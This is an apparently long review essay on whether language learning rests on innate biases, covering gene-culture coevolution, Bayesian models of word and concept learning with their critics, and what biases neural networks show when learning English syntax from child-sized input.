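Some researchers doubt that genes change too slowly to adapt to language. *An integrated model of gene-culture coevolution of language mediated by phenotypic plasticity* summarises several objections by Szabolcs Számadó and colleagues. Adaptation can be very fast in a large, varied population, and by one estimate, human genes have changed more than 100 times faster over the last 40,000 years than during most of human evolution. Selection can also produce systems that deal with change, as the immune system does with new diseases. These points suggest that rapid adaptation is possible, but a comparable system for language would be a flexible way of learning, which is what Chater and colleagues expect selection to favour.

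A stronger reply is that some features of language may not have changed at all. Word order varies between languages, but every known language builds sentences from smaller parts. A bias towards such a shared feature would stay useful however fast vocabulary and word order changed. The moving-target argument therefore counts much more against innate knowledge of arbitrary, changeable details than against innate knowledge of universal features. Anyone who proposes that natural selection made a universal feature innate still has to explain why languages had that feature before the genes evolved. If languages had it because it was useful or easy to process, it might have persisted without any genetic change.

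Chomsky's account doesn't rely on gradual adaptation to languages. *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (2014), which he co-wrote, rejects the assumption that language is the same as communication, and denies that the evolution of communication can explain how syntax works. On this view, the ability to combine words by the operation "merge" appeared fairly recently and has hardly changed since. It never had to adapt to changing languages, so Chater and colleagues' argument doesn't apply to it. But such a small endowment could explain why all languages have phrases and still leave children to learn most of what distinguishes English from Japanese.

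Other nativists argue from what infants know about things besides language. *UG Is Still a Viable Hypothesis* (2016), a commentary that defends Universal Grammar against criticism by Daniel Everett, notes that young infants and some animals have a basic understanding of number, apparently based on innate principles. This shows that evolution can produce innate knowledge of a particular subject. The example is weaker evidence about language, because quantities behaved the same way for millions of years before anyone spoke.

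### Why culture may make strong biases unnecessary

Thompson, Kirby and Smith (2016), in *Culture Shapes the Evolution of Cognition*, give another reason to doubt that strong biases evolved, which would apply even if languages were stable. A weak bias can produce a universal pattern when languages pass along a chain of learners. If a weak bias leads people to the same language as a strong one, natural selection can't favour the strong one.

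Suppose learners choosing between languages A and B hear one sentence, which points to the right language 55 per cent of the time, and then always choose the more probable language. In a community that speaks A, a learner with no preference ends up with A 55 per cent of the time. A prior of just 0.56 in favour of A raises this to 100 per cent. A prior of 0.99 can't improve on that, so selection doesn't favour a stronger bias, and random mutations could weaken a strong bias without anyone speaking differently. *Evolution of speech-specific cognitive adaptations* describes this as culture masking the difference between strong and weak biases.

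The more evidence a learner hears, the stronger its bias must be to affect its choice of language. If the sentence indicates the right language 80 per cent of the time, a prior of 0.6 for A has no effect on which language the learner chooses, and only a prior above 0.8 guarantees that it chooses A. Selection could then favour a fairly strong bias, though the benefit would be smaller, because even an unbiased learner would be right 80 per cent of the time.

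The result also depends on how learners choose a language. If they sample from the posterior and the sentence is 80 per cent reliable, a stronger bias helps: in a community that speaks A, a prior of 0.6 gives them a 74 per cent chance of learning A, and a prior of 0.9 gives them a 92 per cent chance. But selection might also act on the way people choose. With a prior of 0.6, two learners in this community who choose the most probable language will agree 68 per cent of the time, while two who sample will agree 62 per cent of the time. If being understood matters, evolution should favour learners who choose the most probable language, and for them strong and weak biases more often lead to the same choice.

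Thompson and colleagues conclude that weak biases should be the default assumption wherever culture is involved. *Language can't be hard wired in the brain* (2016), the University of Edinburgh's announcement of the study, went further and said that the strong nativism of some theories "simply can't evolve". The model supports the more cautious conclusion. It shows that selection for speaking like one's neighbours does little to favour strong biases, but a strong bias could still arise for another reason, for example as a side effect of how the brain develops.

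In *The continuing legacy of nature versus nurture in biolinguistics*, Bowling (2017) objects to separating the contributions of culture and biology, because genes and culture shape each other. This is a fair criticism of the claim that culture rather than biology explains the structure of language. It is a weaker criticism of models like this one, in which learners inherit biases genetically and languages culturally, and the biases and languages affect each other.

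### Limits on memory, processing and communication

Chater and colleagues conclude that most of the genetic basis for learning language is older than language, and that languages have adapted to the brain. If so, some of what looks like a prior about grammar may come from abilities and limits that people would have even without language.

A learner's prior could come from limits on memory. English speakers can follow "the rat the cat chased escaped", but hardly anyone can follow "the rat the cat the dog bit chased escaped", which adds another clause of the same kind. *The language faculty that wasn't* argues that people handle nested clauses with a general ability to learn sequences, which would explain why they cope with one or two levels but not many. Such a limit could affect languages without being a belief about which ones are likely. It may prevent learners from using certain sentences,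 which then disappear from the speech that the next generation hears.

Even a general ability may have adapted to language to some extent. In *Modeling Coevolution between Language and Memory Capacity during Language Origin*, Gong and Shuai (2015) simulated people who inherited memory capacity genetically and language culturally. Memory capacity started low and rose as a shared language developed. A larger memory would help with many tasks besides language, so it would be a general ability even if it evolved partly for language.

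Processing speed is the basis of Charles Yang's Tolerance Principle, which limits a rule for N items to N/ln N exceptions. Pearl explains that a child should adopt a rule only if it makes finding the right form faster on average. Suppose a child has memorised the past tenses of 100 verbs and searches through them from the most common to the rarest. Because people use a few verbs much more often than the rest, the search takes about 100/ln 100, or 22, steps on average. If the child has a rule with exceptions, she must first check that a verb isn't one of them, so using the rule takes about as many steps as there are exceptions. The rule is therefore worth having only if it has no more than about 22 exceptions. Pearl considers the principle promising but notes that little evidence so far shows that children use it. The main evidence is an experiment with five- to eight-year-olds.

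Communication affects language differently from memory. Smith (2018), in *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty*, reviews later experiments in which the pressure to distinguish meanings came from real communication. When pairs of people used an invented language to communicate before passing it on to new learners, its names developed parts that stood for parts of the meaning. Pairs who communicated without passing the language on mostly kept the unsystematic names they began with, so communication alone was not enough to produce this structure.

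The need to communicate also affects how far speakers extend a construction. Perek and Goldberg (2017) taught adults an artificial language and found that learners used verbs in new ways when this better expressed what they meant. Learners were more cautious with a verb if they had heard it in one construction where the other would have suited the meaning better. The verb model cannot represent this because its constructions have no meanings.

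General cognitive biases can still have effects that occur only in language. For instance, a general preference for simplicity can lead people to put adjectives and numerals on the same side of the noun. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* makes this point in its subtitle, "Domain-General Biases Have Domain-Specific Effects". A bias about word order is therefore poor evidence of an innate ability specific to language.

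### Where does the regress end?

Every Bayesian learner begins with something it hasn't learned. A learner's prior for a verb may come from an expectation about verbs in general, but that expectation must come from somewhere too. Researchers can add another level to the model so that it learns this expectation, but the new level then needs its own prior. Kemp and colleagues accept that the top level of any such model must be given in advance, along with the way each level produces the one below.

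The unlearned part of the prior can be weak. In the marble model, it is a slight expectation that bags will be uniform, and changing its strength had little effect on the results. A model with only one level could make the same predictions, but its prior would have to specify directly how evidence about each bag changes expectations about every other bag. That prior would look like detailed innate knowledge, even though it follows from a few simple assumptions at a higher level.

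These learners start with more than their top-level prior, however. The shape model already treated shape, colour and texture as separate features, and the verb model began with a set of constructions. Pearl points out that a learner must know what to count before it can learn from counting. She also sees a close link between overhypotheses and Chomsky's parameters. A parameter that puts the main word first in every kind of phrase is an overhypothesis, because evidence about verbs then also bears on prepositions. Nativists can therefore use hierarchical models too, with innate parameters at the top.

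The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that if learning means testing hypotheses, the learner must already be able to represent each hypothesis before testing it, so learning can't produce new basic concepts. On this reading, every Bayesian model is nativist. Kemp and colleagues distinguish two senses of "hypothesis space" that help answer him. It can mean every state the learner could reach from any possible input, or only the hypotheses the learner is considering now, a set that can grow. Any learner, including a neural network, has a space of the first kind. A child who could learn Japanese has Japanese in that space from birth, but that doesn't mean she was born knowing it.

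Perfors and colleagues say that almost everyone accepts some innate constraints, and that the disagreement is about how strong and how specific to language they are. Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, describes contemporary nativism as mainly a claim that people have learning mechanisms for particular subjects, with innate structure and content. By that standard, a Bayesian model is nativist if its unlearned part includes grammatical parameters, and empiricist if it includes only general abilities such as a preference for simplicity. The philosopher Matteo Colombo similarly argued in 2018 that the Bayesian approach favours neither side but lets both describe their proposed mechanisms precisely.

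The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Innateness and Language* sets out three ways to answer a nativist who claims that some piece of grammar requires innate knowledge. An empiricist can deny that speakers have the knowledge, show that the input contains enough information to learn it, or show that the innate abilities it requires aren't specific to language. Hierarchical models mainly help with the second, because they let a learner get evidence for a general principle from sentences that seem unrelated to it.

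Some philosophers would rather not ask whether language is innate. The encyclopedia's main entry, *Innateness and Language*, calls the question "somewhat ill-posed" because "language" covers many things. *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* goes further, suggesting that innateness may not be a useful concept for explaining recent developments in human thought, many of which seem to depend on general abilities and a long childhood.

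The dispute still has testable consequences for at least some biases. If a bias is learned, changing what children experience should change when it appears, and this happened when 17-month-olds practised with objects grouped by shape. Researchers can't run the same test on the expectation that sentences have phrases, because every child grows up hearing a language that has them.

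## How well does the same account explain learning outside grammar?

If the priors that guide language learning come partly from general abilities, a Bayesian account should also explain how people learn other things. Tests outside grammar have the advantage that researchers can sometimes find out what people expected before seeing any examples.

### Learning a word from one Dalmatian or three

Suppose someone points to a Dalmatian and calls it a "fep". The word could mean "Dalmatian", "dog" or "animal", and seeing two more Dalmatians called "feps" would rule none of these out. But if "fep" meant "dog", it would be a strange coincidence for all three examples to be Dalmatians. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) tested whether people respond to such coincidences, as the size principle predicts.

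In one experiment, 22 adults were taught invented words from photographs of one or three objects, then asked to pick out other examples from 24 pictures of animals, vegetables and vehicles. A version for 36 children aged three and four used toys, with terriers in place of Dalmatians. The percentages in the table show how often people extended the word to other objects, averaged over all three categories, but the labels describe only the animals.

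| Examples of the word | Adults: other dogs | Adults: other animals | Children: other dogs | Children: other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian (or terrier) | 76 | 9 | 40 | 17 |
| Three Dalmatians (or terriers) | 16 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Three kinds of dog | 91 | 4 | 75 | 8 |
| Three kinds of animal | 91 | 87 | 88 | 62 |

Both groups narrowed the meaning after three similar examples. When children saw only one toy, the experimenter named it three times, so they heard the word as often as the children who saw three toys. The difference in how these children understood the word must therefore come from the number of toys they saw.

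To build a hypothesis space, Xu and Tenenbaum asked the adults to rate how similar pairs of objects were. A program put the most similar objects into groups, then combined these into larger groups to form a tree. Each group is a possible meaning, with Dalmatians inside dogs and dogs inside animals. A group's height in the tree, from 0 to 1, measures how much its members differ, and the model uses this as a stand-in for the size of the category. For n examples that all belong to group h, the likelihood is

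P(examples | h) ∝ 1 / (height(h) + 0.05)ⁿ,

and the prior is

P(h) ∝ height(next larger group) − height(h).

This prior favours groups that stand out from their surroundings. The group of all dogs scores 0.131, while a smaller group of dogs with large white patches scores 0.023. The probability that the word applies to a new object is the sum of the posterior probabilities of all the meanings that include that object.

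A simplified example shows how the two parts combine. Suppose a learner considers only two meanings for a new word, "Dalmatian" and "dog", initially finds "dog" ten times as probable, and thinks there are four times as many dogs as Dalmatians. After the learner hears the word used for one Dalmatian, the odds are 10 to 4 in favour of "dog", so the learner extends the word to a Labrador with probability 0.71. After three Dalmatians, the odds are 10 to 64, and the probability falls to 0.14.

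The full model's predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the adults' average answers. Adults extended words to other dogs more readily than the model predicted, so the researchers made "dog", "truck" and "pepper" ten times as probable in the prior, which raised the correlation to 0.99. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because they chose the factor of ten to fit these answers and the correlation covers only twelve averages. The children's answers are a better test. With a tree based on adults' ratings, the correlation was 0.91 without the extra factor and 0.89 with it. Adults may have learned from experience that people usually call a Dalmatian a "dog".

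The rival models that Xu and Tenenbaum tried did worse. A version of their model without the size principle did not narrow the word's meaning after three examples of Dalmatians. A learner following the subset principle would choose "Dalmatian" after just one example, which neither adults nor children did.

### Concepts built from simple rules

People can also learn arbitrary categories, such as things that are green or triangular. Rational Rules, a 2008 model by Noah Goodman and colleagues, represents a category as a formula that combines features with "and" and "or". A probabilistic grammar generates the formulas, so short ones tend to have higher priors. The likelihood allows for some mislabeled examples, so a simple rule with a few exceptions can have a higher posterior than a complicated rule with none.

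*Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths, 2024) compares this model with the results of older experiments. In one experiment, each object had four yes-or-no features, so 16 different objects were possible. People learned to sort nine of them into categories A and B, then classified all 16. The rule "anything without the first feature is an A" is right for seven of the nine. People classified a new object with none of the features as an A 82 per cent of the time, and the model did so 95 per cent of the time. Over all 16 objects, the model accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

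Another experiment compared six categories of objects with three features. The model's error rate was zero when only one feature mattered, 17 per cent when two particular features had to match, 24 or 25 per cent for three more complicated categories, and 48 per cent for the category of objects with an even number of features. The order of difficulty is the same for people.

These successes depend partly on the rate of wrong labels assumed in the model. The model's figures use a rate of about 27 per cent for the first experiment and about 5 per cent for the second. At 27 per cent, the model would wrongly predict that people find the two-feature rule harder than one of the more complicated categories.

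### Guessing how long things last

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, asked 350 students to predict everyday quantities from a single piece of information. One question was how much a film would earn in total if it had taken $10 million so far. If t is the amount so far and T is the total, Bayes' rule gives

P(T | t) ∝ P(T) × 1/T, for T ≥ t.

The prior P(T) came from real data, such as the takings of 5,302 films. The likelihood is 1/T, on the assumption that someone is equally likely to hear about a film at any point in its earnings. The model's prediction is the median of the posterior.

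The prediction depends on the shape of the prior. Life spans cluster around 75 years, so the model predicts about 75 for a man of 18 or 39, and slightly more than his present age for a man of 96. Most films earn modest amounts, but a few earn far more. If a film has taken t so far, the probability that its total will exceed x is (t/x)^γ, where a smaller γ means that huge successes are more common. The model predicts the median total, 2^(1/γ) × t, which for films is about 1.5t, or $60 million for a film that has taken $40 million. This rule would fail for life spans, because it would predict that a ten-year-old will die at 15 and a 75-year-old at 112.

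The students' median predictions followed the appropriate pattern for life spans, film takings, film lengths, poem lengths and the terms of US representatives. They were also close for cake baking times, which have an irregular distribution. The researchers did not adjust the model to fit these answers, which is a considerable strength. The students had presumably learned the distributions, at least roughly, from experience.

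### Choosing the assumptions afterwards

In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, Bowers and Davis argue that Bayesian modellers can explain almost any behaviour by choosing suitable priors and likelihoods after seeing the results. For example, objects seem to move more slowly when they contrast less with their background. In 2002, Yair Weiss and colleagues explained this with a model whose prior favours slow movement and has more influence when the image is unclear, but they had no independent evidence for that prior. Other researchers found that fast objects can seem even faster at low contrast. One of the original modellers and a colleague wrote that the model could fit such a result too, with a prior that rises again at high speeds.

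The everyday predictions seem less open to this objection, because their priors came from records. But Marcus and Davis (2013) point out that the likelihood also needs evidence. In one question, students predicted a poem's length from the position of a friend's favourite line. In the model, every line was equally likely to be the favourite. But in an online collection of favourite passages, most were the first or last line of a poem, with last lines about twice as common. So if line 12 is someone's favourite, there is a good chance that the poem ends there. Films similarly earn most of their money early. *The Dark Knight* took $158 million of its $533 million in three days, so a film that is still showing has probably earned most of its total. On that assumption, the students' predictions for films were too high.

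The graphs also made the fit look closer than it was. A poem with a twelfth line has at least twelve lines, so even a poor prediction of its total length is partly right. When Marcus and Davis plotted the number of remaining lines instead, the gap between the model and the students was obvious.

In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) reply to Bowers and Davis by distinguishing a framework from the models built with it. An experiment can refute a particular Bayesian model but not Bayesian modelling in general, just as it can't refute the general idea of explaining thought with neural networks. They add that neural network models involve at least as many choices, including the architecture and the training data, and that Bayesian modellers have to state their assumptions openly.

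Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, agree that other models are flexible too. They object that Bayesians often claim to have fewer adjustable assumptions. Stating a prior openly makes it easier to criticise, as the dispute about poems shows, but doesn't make it correct.

### Ignoring the mechanism

Matt Jones and Bradley Love objected in 2011 to what they called "Bayesian fundamentalism", the attempt to explain behaviour from the task and the environment with little attention to how the mind works. Nick Chater and several other leading Bayesians replied that nobody held this position.

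Griffiths and colleagues rely on Marr's distinction between why an answer is right and how the mind reaches it. Aerodynamics explains why wings keep a bird in the air, and this is compatible with a biologist's account of its muscles and bones. Similarly, the mind need not carry out explicit Bayesian calculations to reach the right answer. A person might store examples in memory and recall the ones most similar to the present case. The stored examples would act like a sample from the prior, and similarity would act like the likelihood.

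Critics say this makes the models harder to test. Bowers and Davis point out that a model with no mechanism makes no predictions about response times or the effects of brain damage. A good fit also can't show that people hold the prior in the model, because a simpler mechanism might give the same answers. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, asked whether the accurate predictions came from what each individual knew or from combining many people's guesses. Their model assumed that each person relies on just two memories, and it fitted the original results as well as the Bayesian model did. This is possible because the median of many poorly informed guesses can be accurate even if nobody knows the whole distribution.

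Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues ran new experiments in 2009, using chains in which people's answers determined later questions. The Bayesian model did better than the two-memory model. Bowers and Davis consider the two-memory model a weak rival, since Mozer and colleagues never meant it as a realistic theory. Bowers and Davis suggest that students may know that life expectancy is about 75 and add a few years for anyone older. That could explain the answers about life spans, but the other quantities would need their own rules.

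### When people get the answer wrong

People often depart from the Bayesian answer, even when they have all the numbers they need. Suppose that 5 people in 1,000 have a disease. A test detects 99.5 per cent of cases, but also gives a positive result for 1 per cent of healthy people. Someone with a positive result has the disease with probability

(0.005 × 0.995) / (0.005 × 0.995 + 0.995 × 0.01) ≈ 0.33.

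Bowers and Davis cite a 1982 report in which 95 of 100 doctors given a problem of this kind answered with a figure close to the likelihood, which here is 99.5 per cent. These doctors apparently ignored the prior.

Marcus and Davis suspect that researchers report the tasks people do well and overlook similar ones they do badly. One Bayesian model explained how people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall. It assumed that they apply Newton's laws correctly but see the blocks' positions imprecisely. Marcus and Davis applied the model to weights on a balance beam, which involve the same physics. It predicted that people would always be right, but children and many adults make systematic mistakes, such as counting the weights and ignoring their distance from the centre.

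Griffiths and colleagues reply that Bayesian modellers rarely try to show that people are optimal, and instead compare behaviour with an optimal solution to find out what problem people might be solving and what they assume. They acknowledge that the study of everyday predictions did argue for optimality, and say that such arguments need strong constraints on the model. Bowers and Davis find this reply hard to reconcile with the many papers that describe human performance as close to optimal.

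Mistakes with stated percentages are limited evidence about how children learn words, because children learn from examples and don't have to do arithmetic. The balance beam is a more serious problem for the model of intuitive physics, because the model's assumptions apply equally well to both tasks. More generally, a theory that predicts Bayesian answers in only some tasks should specify those tasks in advance.

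### The best that a limited mind can do

*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) explains what "optimal" means using the example of a biologist who has found a new insect species. Suppose the average lengths of insect species have a mean of 10 cm and a standard deviation of 3 cm, while insects of the same species vary with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Three members of the new species measure 16, 12 and 15 cm. Their average is 14.3 cm, but the Bayesian estimate of the species' average length is 13.8 cm, because the prior pulls it towards 10. If species do vary in this way, no other method gives better probabilistic predictions, on average over all species. This guarantee ignores the time and memory the calculation takes.

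Exact Bayesian inference is often intractable, so a more realistic standard is the best a learner can do with limited computation. One way to save effort is to draw a single sample from the posterior instead of finding the most probable answer. Suppose one of two answers has a posterior probability of 0.8. A learner who always chooses that answer is right 80 per cent of the time. One who draws a single sample is right 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and one who draws three and takes the majority is right 74 per cent of the time. If sampling takes up nearly all the time, the single-sample learner can answer three questions, about two of them correctly, while the three-sample learner answers one. Drawing more samples is worthwhile only if mistakes have serious consequences.

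Griffiths and colleagues report that the range of answers to the everyday questions resembled the posterior, as it would if each person gave a single sample from it. Sampling would also explain how a group's median could be accurate when individual guesses were not. On this account, people who have more time or more to gain should draw more samples, and so choose the most probable answer more often.

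Binz and colleagues propose finding good limited learners by training neural networks on many related tasks while restricting their complexity. Researchers can then compare people with the best learner of a given complexity. This standard is more realistic, but it adds an assumption about the limit, and a modeller could choose the limit that best fits people's mistakes. Evidence for the limit should therefore not come only from the behaviour it explains.

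### Measuring a prior in one task to predict another

Marcus and Davis argue that a good fit can't validate a model without independent evidence of people's priors. A convincing test would measure the prior in one task, use it unchanged to predict behaviour in another, and compare the predictions with those of a plausible rival model.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum ran a small test of this kind in their study of everyday predictions, after students overestimated the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs. They asked 35 other students how long a pharaoh typically ruled, and the median answer was 30 years, almost twice the true figure. With the real distribution as its prior, the model predicts a total reign about 6 years longer than the time a pharaoh has already ruled. With a prior based on the 30-year answer, the difference is about 12 years, which closely matches the first group's predictions.

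This is better evidence than a prior fitted to the predictions themselves, but the second group supplied only one number, and the researchers took the shape of the prior from historical data. A simpler rule based on the same mistaken belief might also have predicted longer reigns. For time spent on hold, the researchers had no agreed distribution, so they tried three shapes and kept the one that best fitted the students' answers. That estimates people's prior if the Bayesian account is right, but does not test the account.

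The hypothesis space in the word-learning study was partly independent of the word-learning task. It came from similarity ratings, a separate task, but the adults gave these ratings after learning the words. They were also told to consider the same aspects of the objects that had mattered to them when choosing what the words meant. Ratings from people who had never seen the words would have been more independent.

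A prior that explains one task sometimes fails in another. In a puzzle by Peter Wason, people see cards showing A, K, 2 and 7, and test the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 2 on the other". Many turn over the A and the 2, although only the A and the 7 could disprove the rule. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater showed in 1994 that the A and the 2 are the most informative choices if people assume that both symbols are rare. But the model fit 65 experiments in which people judged whether conclusions followed from similar rules only with the opposite assumption. Oaksford and Chater reply that people treat the rule as a guess in the first task and as a fact in the second. That is plausible, but it needs evidence beyond the answers it explains.

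Researchers could test priors over languages in the same way. The penalties in the model of word-order learning came from experiments in which adults heard 70 per cent of phrases in one order. Researchers could keep those penalties fixed and predict what people would do after hearing 60 or 90 per cent, or which order a chain of learners would eventually adopt. Predicting the result of the chain would be the harder test, because it involves a different task and small errors in the prior could build up from one learner to the next.

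## What biases do neural networks bring to language?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to reduce the network's errors. A language model is usually a network that has learned to predict each word of a text from the words before it. An ordinary language model has no explicit prior over languages, but it can handle sentences it has never encountered, so it must have some inductive bias.

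### The prior in random weights

Even before training, a neural network is far more likely to compute some functions than others. Take a single artificial neuron with two inputs, each of which is +1 or −1. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the two products and a third number, and outputs "yes" if the total is positive and "no" otherwise. There are four possible pairs of inputs, so there are sixteen ways to answer yes or no to all four. Suppose the two weights and the third number are drawn independently from the same bell curve, centred on zero.

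| Kind of function | How many | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on at most one input, such as "always yes" | 6 | 10.8% |
| Singles out one pair, such as "yes only if both are +1" | 8 | 4.4% |
| Depends on whether the two inputs match | 2 | 0 |

These probabilities are a prior over functions. The prior favours the simplest functions and excludes the last two, although a network with an extra layer of neurons could compute those too.

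In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) estimated the prior for networks with ten layers of 40 neurons and seven yes-or-no inputs. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. The researchers drew random weights 100 million times and measured each function's complexity by how far its list of 128 outputs could be compressed. A function's probability roughly halved with each extra bit of complexity, much as in Solomonoff's universal prior.

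The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, which cancels out the halving of each function's probability. A random network is therefore about as likely to compute some function with a complexity of 100 bits as some function with a complexity of 20. If each function's probability halved only with every two extra bits, the 100-bit functions would together be 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, times as likely as the 20-bit ones. A network with that prior would nearly always fit its examples with a complicated function, even when a simple one would do.

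To test whether the prior matters after training, Mingard and colleagues started the same kind of network from larger random weights, which weakens the preference for simplicity. They trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until they got all 64 right. Picking at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit those examples would be no better than guessing on the other 64 inputs. When the target function was simple, the networks that started with small weights made significantly fewer mistakes on the new inputs, but both versions did badly when it was very complex. The two versions differed only in their starting weights, so this is good evidence that the prior affects what a trained network learns.

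The researchers also multiplied the prior by an approximate likelihood to predict how complex the trained networks' functions would be. The predictions matched the main trends for different targets and amounts of data. Training therefore seems to give roughly the same result as repeatedly drawing random weights and keeping only the networks that fit the examples. In image classifiers, larger starting weights also led to more mistakes, but those networks are too big for the full Bayesian calculation.

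None of these networks learned a language, and what is simple for a network may not be simple in a linguist's notation. A preference for simple functions could lead a network toward or away from phrase structure, depending on what it has to predict.

### What design and training add

A network's architecture, meaning how its parts are connected, makes some patterns easier to learn than others. Recurrent networks process a sentence one word at a time and carry forward a summary of limited size. Transformers, which most current language models use, can directly access any earlier word within a long stretch of text. A large network of either kind can represent almost any pattern. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, point out that the limits on what such a network can represent matter less than its soft preferences among the patterns it can represent.

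The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, may add its own biases. Mingard and colleagues found that it mostly follows the prior in their small networks, but they suspect that much of the recent progress in large models comes from biases the optimiser adds. The length of training also matters, as does the training objective, which determines which of the network's predictions count as errors. Experiments on English questions show that the objective can have a large effect.

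### Why early networks moved the wrong auxiliary

In studies published in 2018 and 2020, R. Thomas McCoy, Robert Frank and Tal Linzen tested whether networks would form questions by moving the first auxiliary or the main one. The training examples fitted both rules. For instance, both turn "my walrus does move the dogs that do wait" into "does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" They differ on "my walrus who doesn't sing does move", where moving the first auxiliary gives "doesn't my walrus who sing does move?" Recurrent networks failed to learn to move the main auxiliary. In the 2020 study, only networks that received each sentence's phrase structure along with its words generalised correctly.

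Other researchers later reported that transformers failed in the same way. But in 2023 Shikhar Murty and colleagues found that transformers learned the phrase-based rule if training continued long after the models got every training example right.

*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) traced the disagreement to the training objective. In the experiments that failed, the network read a statement and was trained to predict only the question. Murty's transformers were language models, trained to predict every word of both the statement and the question. Ahuja and colleagues compared these two objectives and three others on tasks that included English and German questions, passive sentences and verb agreement. With nearly every objective, the networks got almost all sentences of familiar kinds right, but only language modelling consistently gave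 good results on new kinds.

For English questions, the language models chose the right auxiliary about 76 per cent of the time, averaged over five runs with different random starting weights. Some runs reached 100 per cent and others were much lower. The best alternative objective, which reached 60 per cent, was also the most like language modelling. The network predicted words in order but was graded only on the question. A recurrent network also learned the phrase-based rule when trained as a language model but failed when graded only on questions. The early failures were therefore due at least partly to the objective, and don't show that recurrent networks need phrase structure built in.

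The training data also included statements like "my walrus who doesn't sing does move", which the network only had to copy. A language model has to predict the words of these statements too, and knowing about phrases often helps. Ahuja and colleagues checked this explanation with the method that Perfors and colleagues had used to compare whole grammars. Transformers tended to generalise by phrases when a phrase-structure grammar had a higher posterior than a regular one, but not in a case where the regular grammar had the higher posterior. This is a correlation across a few artificial datasets, but it supports the explanation that Perfors and colleagues proposed for children.

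A single network can contain parts that follow different rules, so a score of 76 per cent doesn't mean that each network follows one rule three-quarters of the time. Ahuja and colleagues studied a partly trained network that chose the right auxiliary in 30 per cent of the new sentences. Switching off one set of its components left a smaller network that was right every time, and switching off another set left one that always moved the first auxiliary. The researchers could still find both kinds of smaller network for most of the rest of training. When they added 10,000 examples that fitted only the phrase-based rule, they could no longer find a part of the network that followed the first-auxiliary rule.

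### Training on as much language as a child hears

The walrus sentences come from a small artificial grammar. To find out what networks learn from more realistic input, Xiulin Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, created a set of tests called POSH-Bench. It covers four parts of English grammar that linguists often cite in arguments for innate knowledge:

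- **Questions**, where the main auxiliary has to move.
- **Islands**, phrases that block certain questions. English speakers say "who did he trust after seeing Jack?" but not "who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
- **Binding**, which determines what words like "herself" refer to. In "the boy said the girl likes herself", the word can't be changed to "himself".
- **"Wanna"**, which is wrong in "who do you wanna laugh?"

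The researchers trained networks on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. Most estimates of how many words children hear by age five fall between 10 and 50 million. About three-quarters of the words in the three smaller collections came from transcribed speech, including film subtitles and speech to children, and the rest came from stories and simple articles. The researchers removed every sentence they counted as direct evidence for the rules being tested, such as the rare questions that show which auxiliary moves.

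The test contains 4,500 pairs of sentences, with one grammatical sentence in each pair. A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The table shows the percentages for transformers and for a much simpler model that predicts each word from the previous four. The 100-million-word collection still contained the direct evidence.

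| | 10 million | 30 million | 50 million | 100 million | Simple model, 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68 | 72 | 72 | 82 | 64 |
| Questions | 56 | 55 | 54 | 52 | 58 |
| Binding | 53 | 58 | 65 | 73 | 43 |
| "Wanna" | 78 | 70 | 85 | 92 | 74 |

With 10 million words, the transformers were already above chance on all four, though only just for binding. But the simple model, which cannot represent phrases, did better than the transformers on questions at every size, so their score on questions is not evidence that they had learned the phrase-based rule. The results for "wanna" are also doubtful. One test pair contrasts "when do you wanna laugh?" with "who do you wanna laugh?", and a model could prefer the first just because "who" and "laugh" rarely go together in this way. The simple model scored 77 per cent on "wanna" after 10 million words, almost the same as the transformer.

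Binding provides the best evidence of grammatical learning, because the transformers improved steadily while the simple model stayed below chance. The transformers also did better than the simple model on islands. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, scored higher than transformers on islands at every size, but fell below chance on questions once they had 50 million words. Different architectures can therefore generalise differently from the same text.

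Restoring the direct evidence at its natural rate made no consistent difference. Pullum and Scholz disagreed with Legate and Yang about whether children hear enough decisive questions, but a few more or fewer hardly affected these networks. The kind of text had a larger effect. Networks trained on 10 million words of Wikipedia got only 26 per cent of the "wanna" pairs right, probably because "wanna" is so rare there.

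Children's scores on related tests rise quickly between the ages of three and six. Xiulin Yang and colleagues collected these figures from earlier studies:

| | Younger children | Older children |
|---|---|---|
| Islands like "who did he trust Jack after seeing?" | 67% (age 3) | 78% (age 4) |
| Islands inside complex noun phrases | 55% (ages 3–4) | 93% (ages 4–5) |
| Questions | 38% (3 years 2 months to 4 years 7 months) | 80% (4 years 7 months to 5 years 11 months) |
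| Binding | 58% (ages 4 to 4½) | 89% (ages 6 to 6½) |

The two tables aren't directly comparable, because the children had to speak or act out sentences. For questions, this difference probably favors the networks. The children's scores come from the experiment with Jabba, in which they made many mistakes but never moved the wrong auxiliary. The networks only had to avoid that one mistake, but they made it nearly half the time.

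Neural networks have difficulty learning these rules from as little language as a child hears, but more text eventually helps. The original GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI trained on 40 gigabytes of text, got 79 per cent of the question pairs right, and GPT-5.4 scored above 90 per cent on every part of the test.

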